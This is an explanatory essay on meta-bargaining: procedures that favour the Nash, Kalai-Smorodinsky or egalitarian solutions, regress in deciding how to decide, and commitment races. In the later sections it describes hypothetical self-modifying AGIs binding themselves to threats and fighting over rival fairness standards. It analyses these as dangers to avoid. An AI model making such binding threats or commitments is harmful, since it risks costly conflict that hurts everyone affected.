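An agent that rewrites itself has to adopt a standard before it knows what it will bargain over. If everyone settled their differences by van Damme's procedure, Nash's rule would be the only standard in the class that two such agents could both adopt without either ever having reason to regret its choice.

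Van Damme also showed that the outcomes these solutions select in any given problem form a set without gaps. Anna and Ben can therefore find a qualifying rule for every outcome on the frontier between (6.67, 6.67) and (8, 6), so the four conditions alone can't narrow their dispute.

### What the procedure assumes

Van Damme's result depends on which rules the parties may name. Suppose Ben could name a rule that gives him everything. He would demand 10 and Anna 8, and after they struck out every outcome that exceeded these demands, (0, 10) would still be available. Ben would demand 10 again in every round, and the procedure would never produce an agreement. The symmetry condition excludes such a rule.

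The egalitarian solution would also lead to deadlock. Like Nash's rule, it satisfies contraction independence, so Ben's demand would stay at 6.67 and Anna's at 8. But van Damme's class excludes it because it violates scale invariance. Somebody who thinks that fairness requires comparing how much Anna and Ben gain therefore can't propose it even in the first round. Zaire would say that whoever wrote the list of permitted rules decided how the pie was divided.

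Trockel (2002) removed this restriction in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* by using a different meta-bargaining game. The game allows any number of parties, each of whom may name any bargaining solution, and it still supports Nash's solution. The result therefore holds without excluding rival solutions, though it still depends on the parties agreeing to play that game.

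Ben has a good reason not to agree to van Damme's procedure, because accepting it comes close to accepting contraction independence, the axiom he disputes. The procedure works by removing outcomes, and Nash's rule does well under it because the rule satisfies that axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the axiom. In their view, the outcomes that would give Ben between 6.67 and 10 help determine his fair share even if nobody proposes them, because they show how much he could have gained. Anna might answer that Ben gave up those outcomes when he demanded 6.67, but he demanded it as part of a division that also gave her 6.67, and he never agreed to measure his share against a smaller set of outcomes.

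Anna can point out that van Damme replaced contraction independence with a much weaker condition, recursivity, and still derived Nash's rule, so Ben would have to accept less. But Ben's rule satisfies the other axioms and differs from Nash's, so it must violate recursivity too. He can reject recursivity for the same reason he rejected contraction independence.

The procedure can also be wasteful. If Anna names Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and Ben names Nash's, each demands less than the other would have allowed. Their demands of 6.67 and 6 are compatible, so they end up inside the Pareto frontier, with the same outcome as under Armstrong's rule when each named their own favourite. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) criticised the procedure for violating Pareto optimality and repaired it without changing van Damme's conclusions.

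### Other procedures with other winners

The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure in a different way and got a different winner, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) explains that this is the only solution that is optimal, in van Damme's sense, under Chun's version. Chun's procedure also violated Pareto optimality. The 2003 paper modifies the procedure to add some properties it lacked, and the winner stays the same. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's procedure in another way, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. Each of the three main bargaining solutions therefore has a procedure that favours it.

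The parties can also keep the available outcomes fixed and improve what each gets if they fail to agree. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) do this with their Minimal Agreement Procedure, which raises the disagreement point in stages until it approaches the Pareto frontier. Suppose that at each stage, each party is guaranteed the smaller of the two payoffs that their rules select for that party. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both give Anna at least 6.67 and Ben at least 6. If (6.67, 6) becomes the new disagreement point, only a straight stretch of the frontier is better for both parties, and both rules select its midpoint, (7.33, 6.33). Anna and Ben then agree after one step, halfway between their original proposals.

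This version needs a list of permitted rules even more than van Damme's does, because a procedure that builds on what both sides already accept favours the side that accepts less. If Ben could name the rule that gives him everything while Anna named Nash's, her guarantee would stay at 0, while his would rise from 6 to 8 to 9 and approach 10.

*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) studies the counterpart of Xannon's proposal, in which the parties average the outcomes of their two rules, treat the average as a new disagreement point, and repeat until they reach the frontier. If Anna names Nash's rule and Ben names Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they get (7.33, 6.33) immediately. But Anna, like Zaire, can gain by exaggerating. If she instead names the rule that gives her everything, she gets 8.75 and Ben gets 3.75.

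Ben has the same incentive. Naeve-Steinweg proved that each party does best by naming the rule that gives it everything, whatever the other does. If both name such rules, their first average is (5, 5), the next is (6.67, 6.25), and the third is (7.08, 6.46), which lies on the frontier. Game theorists call this outcome the discrete Raiffa solution. As with the pie, the result is moderate when everyone exaggerates, though it is neither of the outcomes that Anna and Ben considered fair.

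In Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (2014), players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or pursue them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. This procedure leads to Nash's solution if it allows no revisions and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's if it allows all of them. To get the rules they prefer, Anna should argue against revisions and Ben for them, and neither needs to mention fairness.

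Egalitarian ideas don't settle the matter either, because they can lead to different solutions. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) proposed a procedure called Unanimous-Concession, which leads to Nash's solution when the parties hold what the paper calls "dual egalitarian criteria". Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, combined two egalitarian standards in another way. One gives the parties equal gains over disagreement, and the other makes them fall equally far short of the best they could have had. He required every party to get at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two standards. In Anna and Ben's case both standards give 6.67 each, so Nash's outcome, which gives Ben only 6, fails the test. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only scale-invariant solution for two parties that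 always passes, and Rachmilevitch proved that no scale-invariant solution always passes for larger groups.

| Procedure | Solution it supports | Anna and Ben get |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme, Trockel | Nash | (8, 6) |
| Chun, and the modified version of 2003 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) |
| Naeve-Steinweg, second change to Chun's procedure | Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67), or (4, 8) if we double Anna's unit |
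| Naeve-Steinweg, averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (7.08, 6.46) |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn | Nash without revisions, Kalai-Smorodinsky with all revisions | (8, 6) or (6.67, 6.67) |
| Marco-Gil and colleagues | Nash, if the parties hold dual egalitarian criteria | (8, 6) under those criteria |
| Anbarci and Yi | No single solution | (7.33, 6.33) if they name Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky and use the version above |

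Anna will now propose van Damme's procedure and Ben will propose Chun's, so they have the same dispute one level up, with the same payoffs at stake. They could split the difference, but that is a third procedure, and Anna could refuse it too. Suppose Anna insists on (8, 6) at every level, while Ben always offers the midpoint between his last proposal and hers. The payoff he proposes for himself falls from 6.67 to 6.33 to 6.17 and approaches 6. Like Xannon, he ends up giving Anna everything she asked for through a series of compromises that look fair.

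### Arbitrators and rules for proposing rules

An arbitrator could choose for them, but then they must agree on an arbitrator. Vartiainen (2007) cites work by Kim Border and Uzi Segal, who set out conditions on an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions and found support for Nash's solution. An arbitrator who adopted Rachmilevitch's test would choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Both arbitrators could be impartial, neither caring whether Anna or Ben gets more, but Anna would still prefer the one whose chosen solution gives her more.

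The parties could also bargain about the procedure directly. In *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (2024), players who don't have full information about each other negotiate over who gets a good and who pays. Instead of just a price, a player can offer a whole game whose rules determine the allocation and the payments, such as a menu from which the other side chooses. If the other player accepts, they play that game. Otherwise they move to another round after a delay. The players have a great deal of freedom over procedures, but the rules for who may make an offer, when, and what happens after a refusal are still fixed in advance. If Anna and Ben disagreed about those rules, they would need to bargain about them as well.

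In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) describe a procedure in which two players take turns proposing sets of alternatives from which the other must choose. Self-interested players who look ahead will arrive at a particular efficient compromise. But that compromise depends on putting both players' preferences on a common numerical scale, and people with different standards of fairness disagree about which scale to use.

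Two people who have already accepted a procedure, perhaps because it is customary or because neither knew in advance whom it would favour, can still use the theorems to predict which standard it will reward. But if someone knows that a different procedure would benefit them more, the theorems give them no reason to accept this one.

### A procedure that would choose itself

The regress might end at a procedure that selects itself when used to choose among procedures. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai discussed this possibility in the context of AI in 2009, after cousin_it had proposed Freaky Fairness. Wei Dai doubted that giving a machine a decision algorithm would be enough. The machine would also need a way to decide whether one concept of fairness was better than another. Otherwise people would have to supply all the answers, and he didn't think they could be confident enough in those answers.

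Yudkowsky thought the problem might become simpler at each step back. Programmers could write a program to search for the best decision algorithm instead of working it out by hand, just as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't have to reproduce centuries of human chess skill. Cousin_it objected that Deep Blue's openings and much of its method for judging positions had come from human masters. Wei Dai suspected that choosing between decision algorithms was the harder task, because it seemed to involve most areas of philosophy.

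Yudkowsky then suggested that the two tasks might be one. Suppose an algorithm, when told to choose between decision algorithms, reproduces itself. He called this a quining algorithm, after the programming term "quine" for a program that prints its own code. He thought that it could plausibly mean there was no further standard behind the algorithm, provided that no dilemmas were left over.

Wei Dai replied that there are infinitely many quining algorithms, so somebody still has to choose between them.

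A similar test for bargaining solutions supports his point. Suppose we treat the dispute between (8, 6) and (6.67, 6.67) as a new bargaining problem, in which Anna and Ben can pick either outcome or a lottery between them. Nash's rule selects (8, 6) again. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects (7.5, 6.25), the division that gave Ben his demand in the second round of van Damme's procedure, instead of its earlier answer of (6.67, 6.67). This seems to favour Nash's rule.

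But every rule that satisfies contraction independence passes the test, because the outcome it selected before is still available and it chooses that outcome again. The egalitarian solution passes, and so does a rule that always gives Anna as much as possible. Infinitely many weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying, also pass. If Anna's gain has nine times the weight of Ben's, the rule selects (9, 3), and if the weights are reversed, it selects (2, 9). The test therefore eliminates Ben's favourite rule on the basis of the axiom he disputes, and leaves rules that favour either party to almost any degree.

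Zaire would also pass a version of the test by always choosing the procedure that gives Zaire the most pie. Xannon's averaging fails because when the three average their opinions about how to decide, they get a different result from the one they first got by averaging. So being stubborn helps someone pass the test, while being willing to compromise does not.

Two agents with different self-choosing procedures may also find it hard to reason about each other. The forum contributor TsviBT considers such cases in the 2025 essay *Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas*. When two agents decide in the same way and differ only in what they want or know, each can ask what it would do in the other's place, and functional decision theory gives them a reason to cooperate. Differences in what they want or know are easy to separate from how they decide, but a difference in how they decide may be harder to separate.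 Anna can work out what she would want if she had Ben's payoffs. It is less clear what she would learn by asking how she would act if she no longer accepted the reasoning that led her to Nash's rule. TsviBT counts cooperation with someone who has a different idea of fairness among these problems and considers most of them unsolved, although programs that read each other's code can deal with some.

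Yudkowsky's proviso that no dilemmas should be left over might narrow the choice, but Wei Dai asked how anyone would know whether a standard met it. His example was the Solomonoff prior, a way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. It assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the universe, which Wei Dai regarded as an error and Yudkowsky had once thought harmless. An algorithm built on that assumption, or on a bad theory of fairness, could go on choosing itself for ever without discovering the mistake. Wei Dai argued that people often reason badly but can sometimes sense their mistakes and correct them. If Ben rewrote himself around a standard that always chose itself, he would lose that ability just when he needed to be sure he had picked the right standard.

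## Whether to think before committing to fairness

If Anna thinks longer before she commits, she will probably choose a better standard of fairness. She might notice a flaw in Nash's rule, or learn that most of the people she deals with use Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But the longer she thinks about bargaining, the more likely she is to work out what Ben will demand. If he has committed to taking 8 of the 10 units they are dividing, she will be tempted to accept the remaining 2. If he can foresee this, he has a reason to demand 8. She therefore has to decide whether to think before committing, and that decision seems to need thought as well.

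### Deciding how to decide

The same regress can arise for someone who has no opponent. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under standard decision theory, people should act on everything that follows from what they know, so this person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The person could instead weigh the cost of calculating against the benefit, but that takes calculation too, and the person may wonder how much of it to do.

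Economists and philosophers were discussing this regress by around 1990, including Mongin and Walliser (1988) in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* and Holly Smith in 1991. In *Does optimization imply rationality?*, Mongin (2000) later argued that the regress is a serious reason to doubt that optimising is always rational. In daily life people stop asking how to decide after a step or two. Lin (2014) holds that the hard part is explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

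In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what that information implies. It could choose immediately or test the number on a computer first. If it doesn't know whether its computer can manage the test, it could look for a better algorithm, and if it doesn't know where to look, it could try to find that out. Each way of reducing the agent's uncertainty adds an option that the agent may be uncertain about.

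Lipman asks whether this list of options is ever complete, meaning that it contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Adding infinitely many levels, one after another, isn't enough in general. At each level the agent can investigate only the levels below, so a procedure that investigates the first level, then the second, and so on through all the finite levels doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past the finite levels, using the ordinal numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond infinity. He proves that the sequence eventually stops producing new options if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal.

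An economist works through these levels to build a model of the agent, but the agent doesn't have to. In the finished model, the agent picks whatever seems best from the complete list of options, which includes acting at once and every way of thinking further. The regress ends there because no higher level is left to consult.

That doesn't make the choice a good one. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes as given the agent's impressions of how good each option is before any calculation, which may be badly wrong. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself.

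An agent on its own can at least limit how much it spends on the regress. If the agent in the example thinks the two payments are equally likely, it can expect $100 without thinking. If it knew the answer, it would get $100 or $200 with equal probability, which is $150 on average. Thinking therefore can't be worth more than $50 to it, however many levels it considers, and it can decide in advance never to spend more than that.

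Bargaining differs from testing whether a number is prime, because Ben's demand may depend on whether Anna intends to find out what it is. Even a calculation that took no time could leave her worse off, so limiting how long she thinks doesn't limit how much she can lose by thinking. Lipman's 1991 result is about a single decision maker, and he left games to a separate paper. Anna and Ben could each choose the best-looking option from a complete list and still make incompatible demands.

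### When looking first is a weakness

Suppose there is a probability c that Ben has already committed to 8 of the 10 units. Otherwise he checks whether Anna has committed before he decides. If she has, he gives way, and if she hasn't, they split the 10 equally. Anna can either commit without knowing what Ben has done or look first.

| Anna's choice | Ben has committed to 8 | Ben looks first | Average |
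|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to 8 without looking | 0 | 8 | 8(1 − c) |
| Commit to 5 without looking | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − c) |
| Look first | 2 | 5 | 2c + 5(1 − c) |

The blind commitment to 8 earns more on average than looking first when c is below 0.6. If c is 0.2, for example, the commitment earns 6.4 and looking earns 4.4. The threshold is the same as in the population of greedy and flexible agents because the payoffs are the same.

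Learning whether Ben has committed hurts Anna only if he can tell that she will adapt to what she learns. If she could find out secretly, and then make her own commitment before he looked, she would get 2 from a committed Ben and 8 from an uncommitted one. With c at 0.2, she would earn 6.8 on average, which is better than anything in the table.

If Ben can see that she will look before deciding, he demands 8 and she gets 2, but if he can see that she has already committed to 5, his best reply is to take the other 5. Committing early and visibly therefore gets her 3 more if he hasn't yet committed. If there is a chance c that he committed to 8 before he could see anything, a visible commitment to 5 gets her 5(1 − c) on average, which is better than a certain 2 as long as c is below 0.6, as before.

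Anna would earn even more from this Ben by visibly committing to 8, since he gives way to any commitment. She has a reason to stop at 5 only if enough of her potential partners refuse to take less than half.

To use any of these thresholds, Anna needs to estimate c, the chance that Ben has gone through the same reasoning about her and decided to commit. She can estimate it only by thinking about how he thinks, and the better she does this, the closer she comes to knowing his demand. If Ben expects her to work out his demand and then give way, he can safely commit to it. She may therefore prefer to commit on a rough guess. If both guess that c is well below 0.6, both commit to 8 and get nothing.

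The table also leaves out the main benefit of thinking, which is that Anna may find a better standard. Suppose her first definition of a fair share would clash with her partner's 30 percent of the time, and the one she would reach after a week's thought only 10 percent. If a clash leaves her with nothing and a fair agreement gives her 5, committing now earns 3.5 on average, and committing after a week earns 4.5. But there is also a chance q that Ben foresees her week of thought and commits to 8, and that she gives in and gets 2. Thinking is then worth 4.5(1 − q) + 2q, which is more than 3.5 if q is below 0.4. So Anna should think first if q is low, but she can't estimate q without considering how Ben would react to her thinking.

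### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) sets out the general form of this difficulty. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, describes the competitors as consequentialists, meaning agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. They don't care whether somebody else's bad behaviour created the options they face.

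Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

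Which agent commits "first" depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. If Anna can predict on Monday that Ben will commit to 8 on Friday, and she gives way because of her prediction, then Ben has won the race even though he committed later. An agent can therefore fall behind in this race just by thinking carefully about the other side. Self-modification raises the stakes, because an agent that makes itself updateless makes a great many commitments at once, by binding itself to the policy that looked best before any evidence came in.

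The race to commit can end badly even if nobody is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, each finds that it has committed to fighting the other.

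With their three contracts, Anna and Ben might fight such a war over very little. Nash's rule gives Anna 8 and Ben 6, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each of them 6.67, so the choice of rule makes a difference of 1.33 to her and 0.67 to him. If a fight would leave each of them at −90, Anna should insist on Nash's rule only if she thinks the chance that Ben has bound himself to fight over it is below about 1.4 percent. A few minutes' thought about other people's ideas of fairness might persuade her that the chance is higher, but if she is racing to commit first, she may commit before she has done that thinking.

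Kokotajlo considers the objection that no intelligent agent would be stupid enough to commit too early. He replies that agents have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they also have a reason to commit while they can still influence others, and the second reason pushes them to commit before they have learned enough. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer, yet each can gain by stopping a little sooner than the rest. An agent may be very intelligent by the time it meets its opponent and still be bound by a commitment it made when it knew much less.

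A second objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy. He adds that people can't easily bind themselves, while a machine can rewrite its code. Machines may also be better able to prove that they have committed, and harder to retaliate against. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

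He also mentions the hope that any agent hasty enough to lose by racing would fall for so many other bad arguments for acting immediately that it could never become dangerous, but he thinks nobody should count on this. In 2019 he wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but by September 2020 he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

### Would agents who reason alike choose alike?

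One reply is that intelligent agents will all see the danger and avoid it in the same way, by committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) calls this the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni argues that even if everyone who adopts it has the same idea of fairness, it reliably prevents conflict only if one of two implausible assumptions holds.

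The first is that nearly all agents capable enough to take part in important negotiations will adopt the Fair Policy too. If they can't communicate before committing, this requires them to reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the others' choices. Exact copies could do that, but two agents may accept the same decision theory and still apply it differently because they describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in calculation. They may also have to bargain long before they are intelligent enough for such differences to disappear.

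Experience can also lead two agents to different policies, since the best way to bargain depends on the other party. Suppose half of Anna's past partners refused anything less than an equal share of 10, and the rest gave in to any demand. She would have earned 5 by being fair and 4 on average by demanding 8. If only a tenth of Ben's partners refused, he would have earned 7.2 on average by demanding 8. Even if both reasoned perfectly from what they had seen, Anna would become fair and Ben greedy, and they would get nothing when they met.

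Similar reasoning can still have value. If Anna thinks there is a probability r that Ben will choose exactly as she does, and that he will otherwise give in to whatever she demands, then demanding 8 earns 8(1 − r) and demanding 5 earns 5. She should be fair if r is above three-eighths, so even a moderate chance of a link is enough. But either she or Ben might put the chance lower than that. DiGiovanni's main point is that an agent can gain by breaking the link if it can decide independently of its opponent and expects the opponent to concede.

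The other assumption is that the opponent will choose the best reply to whatever policy the agent adopts. But the agent refuses to do this because it doesn't want to be exploited, and its opponent may refuse for the same reason. One commenter suggested that an agent might read its opponent's code, see that the opponent will reject high demands, and moderate its own. DiGiovanni agreed this could happen, but pointed out that an agent committed to a high demand can likewise hope that its opponent will be the one to adapt.

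DiGiovanni still thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. More kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so fair demands are safer. The disagreement is over whether anyone can be confident that agents will avoid such conflict in every important negotiation. Some agreement would always have left both sides better off than conflict, but each may have had good reason, when it committed, to think the risk worth taking.

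More intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem either. A Go player who improves will beat a beginner more easily, but not an opponent who has improved just as much. As Anna and Ben get better at finding ways to avoid a clash, each may also get better at finding ways to take a little more.

### Learning without giving way

An updateless agent seems able to think first and still bargain well. It doesn't have to race to commit, because it can think for as long as it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start.

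DiGiovanni accepts that this prevents careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that ignored useful information which wouldn't have weakened its position. But it doesn't help two updateless agents who meet. Each avoids letting its demand depend on the other's, so they are like two drivers who choose at the same moment. Anna may have thought at the start that she had only a 10 percent chance of meeting someone committed to 8. By that estimate, committing to 8 was worth 7.2 and looking first was worth 4.7. If Ben started with the same estimate, both will hold out for 8 even after learning what the other is doing, and both will get nothing. Two ordinary flexible agents would have received 5 each.

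Defenders of updatelessness point out that an updateless agent needn't fear information, because it can learn everything and then respond to each fact as it would have wanted to in advance. But somebody still has to work out which facts the agent's choices should depend on. Anna can avoid a clash by making her demand depend on Ben's, but then he can take advantage of her. Ignoring his demand prevents this but risks a clash. Which is better depends on what she believed about people like Ben before she learned anything, and different agents will have started with different beliefs.

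She can't avoid this by learning everything first and choosing afterwards what to ignore. If her choice depends on what she has learned, Ben may be able to influence it, and if it doesn't, she is back with her original policy. Even a little reasoning about Ben's incentives counts as learning something about him, so she would have to commit to her policy when she had hardly thought about bargaining. She would also have to convince Ben that she was updateless, which may be hard if most agents respond to new information in the ordinary way.

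As a compromise, an agent can respond fully to whatever it works out by reasoning and be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking. But if Anna adopts this policy and can predict Ben's demand by reasoning alone, she will give way to it, and Ben, who hasn't adopted the policy, will benefit. The compromise works well if nearly everybody adopts it, but anyone who doesn't can exploit the others.

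It is unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. An updateless agent with a greedy policy stakes everything on its first beliefs, like a gambler who bets all their money whenever the odds look good. An agent that adapts never suffers a clash, but opponents who know that it adapts may take most of what it could have gained.

### Possibilities that nobody thought of

An agent that commits early may misjudge some possibilities and fail to think of others. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) tries to handle the second problem. Its example is a game of Chicken in which one driver perfectly predicts the other's policy and chooses the best reply to it. Suppose Anna is the driver whose policy is predicted. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and nothing if she goes straight while the other driver swerves.

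If every opponent is like this, Anna should commit to going straight, because they will all foresee it and swerve. But some reckless drivers may go straight whatever she does. With a chance p of meeting one, she loses 10p on average by always going straight. If she instead swerves whenever the other driver goes straight, she loses 1, because even the ordinary drivers will then go straight. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above one in ten.

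Suppose Anna committed to going straight without having imagined a reckless driver, and then sees a car that isn't swerving. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore this discovery and keep to its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to reckless drivers at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Anna swerves if her answer is one half, but keeps going straight if it is one in twenty, even though the car in front of her may well be reckless.

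Ordinary drivers can exploit this. One who foresees that the idea of reckless drivers will make Anna swerve can drive straight at her to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues find that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised beliefs and also be safe from this trick. To be safe, it would have to ignore such discoveries and sometimes crash into a driver who really is reckless. They think that would be worse than sometimes being exploitable.

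The approach helps when a clash over fairness results from an oversight. If Anna bound herself to Nash's rule before she had heard of any other, she can ask what she would have done had she known that reasonable people use Kalai and Smorodinsky's. She might have decided to accept either. DiGiovanni agrees that open-mindedness would save an agent that had failed to consider another impartial solution. But Ben could also gain by bringing up a standard just because it favours him, and Anna would have to judge afterwards how much weight she should have given to an idea that had not occurred to her.

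Macé and colleagues also list reasons why an open-minded agent might decide to close its mind. Reconsidering takes effort, and the agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs it now rejects. Others may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. If so, an agent has a reason to close its mind before its opponents do, and the race to commit starts again. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an overview last edited in May 2026, describes the approach as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence, but each agent must still decide which probabilities to let change.

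### Commitments that take time to bind

Other proposals give the parties time to think after they have committed. Suppose Anna and Ben can make commitments only by posting them in a public record that everybody trusts. Each commitment stays provisional for one minute. Before the minute is up, whoever posted it must submit a decision to keep or withdraw it, which nobody else may see until the minute has passed. Only the party whose minute ends later may make this decision depend on the other party's.

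If Anna posts a demand for 8, and Ben posts the same demand a second later, before seeing hers, they normally get nothing. With the delay, Ben can submit the decision "withdraw if Anna keeps her demand". She keeps it, so he withdraws and takes 2. He could instead keep his demand and hope that she withdraws out of fear. But both know that only he can make his decision conditional, so she will expect him to.

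Another rule lets Anna and Ben look for an outcome they both prefer. Ben can post a new offer with a later deadline and let Anna make her decision depend on it. In a game of Chicken, he might offer to stop his car and publicly declare her the braver driver if she stops too. But when they are dividing 10 units, no other division is better for both than 8 for Anna and 2 for Ben. The delay prevents a disaster but doesn't make the outcome fair, since Anna gets more because she was a second faster.

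The parties must also give up all other ways of committing, which is hard to enforce on agents that can rewrite themselves. Someone who expects to win a race to commit outside the record has no reason to use it, so the record would be easiest to introduce before anyone knows who is faster. Ben could also get around the rules by announcing publicly that he will never withdraw and paying a trusted third party to submit the sealed decision for him, which would make his threat credible before Anna had to decide. Or he might keep an unreasonable demand, even when it hurts him, to build a reputation for never backing down. And the record comes too late if Anna can predict what Ben will demand before he posts anything.

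### Refusing to look

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. In its account, Anna gives Ben power over her only when she looks at his commitment, for example by running an accurate simulation of him, so she can think about fairness for as long as she likes, commit, and only then look. Ben can do the same. Neither gains by making a threat, because the other will have committed before learning of it.

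Their demands might still be incompatible, so the post adds a rule that keeps small mistakes from becoming disasters. If each side claims 49 percent of a pie, both can have what they claim. If each claims 51 percent, each side first destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each loss justifies a smaller one in return, until both shares settle at 47 percent.

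Both have then lost 2 points by claiming 2 points too much, which is far better than a war. The second penalty has the same purpose as the one in Yudkowsky's rule. Without it, an agent could claim 70 percent in the hope of meeting a gullible partner and lose nothing if it didn't meet one. But if both sides claimed 60 percent and left the other 40, the same rule would reduce them to only 20 percent each. The post relies on very intelligent agents to guess each other's demands more accurately than that.

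Within days, the post's author had found two difficulties. The first is that Anna may not be able to think clearly about what to demand without accidentally imagining Ben well enough to be influenced by him. On April 13 the author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working.

Three days later the author described a second and possibly fatal flaw. Anna could add an exception to her policy, under which she gives in to any opponent that made a greedy commitment before it could have known about the exception. She would then get 2 instead of nothing whenever she meets such an opponent. The exception doesn't seem to encourage greed, since anyone who commits because of it doesn't qualify for it. So every agent, including Anna, appears to gain by adding it. But then an agent that commits to 8 early, without knowing about the exception, gets 8. Greedy commitments would benefit the agents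 that make them as long as those agents don't know this, and the race may return.

A commenter had offered a different reason to think that races end fairly. Turning oneself into an immovable object is a decision, and refusing to deal with the object punishes that decision. If people notice that most immovable objects they meet used to be greedy bargainers, they will refuse to deal with any of them, and bargainers will no longer gain by becoming one.

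The author came to think this might be the better argument, but it depends on whether refusals can affect decisions somebody has already made. Anna's refusal discourages greedy agents that can predict it. An agent too simple to simulate her can't predict her behavior in detail, but it might still guess what she will do if even complicated minds make such choices in simple ways. If it can't, she loses 2 by refusing and deters nobody. By the end, the author claimed only that the rule for shrinking the pie would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

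### Choosing what to think about first

Anna could start with questions that are unlikely to reveal Ben's demand and put off questions about Ben himself. For example, she can compare the axioms behind different bargaining solutions, work out how each solution treats people who dislike risk, and study how well different norms of fairness have worked among people who disagreed. She could also make a limited commitment immediately to apply whatever standard she eventually reaches and never to lower her demand merely because she has found out what her partner wants. That would protect her from giving in while leaving her free to correct mistakes in her idea of fairness.

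Ben would gain less by racing against an agent like this if he could see the commitment. The commitment wouldn't stop him if he had already committed to 8, and it wouldn't prevent a clash if he had sincerely reached a different standard by the same method. There is also no clear line between safe and dangerous subjects to think about. Anna needs to know which standards are common to choose one that won't often clash with other people's, but this knowledge is also evidence about what Ben will demand. If she learns that most people like him insist on Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, she may adopt it because it is the best way to avoid waste or because she is giving in to them, and she may not be able to tell which.

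But she can prepare for a clash without knowing what Ben will demand. A safe Pareto improvement, such as an agreement to settle incompatible demands by a lottery instead of a fight, would make a hasty commitment less harmful whichever standard she had chosen. She would have to arrange it before either of them made a commitment that ruled it out, and in a way that didn't encourage him to demand more.
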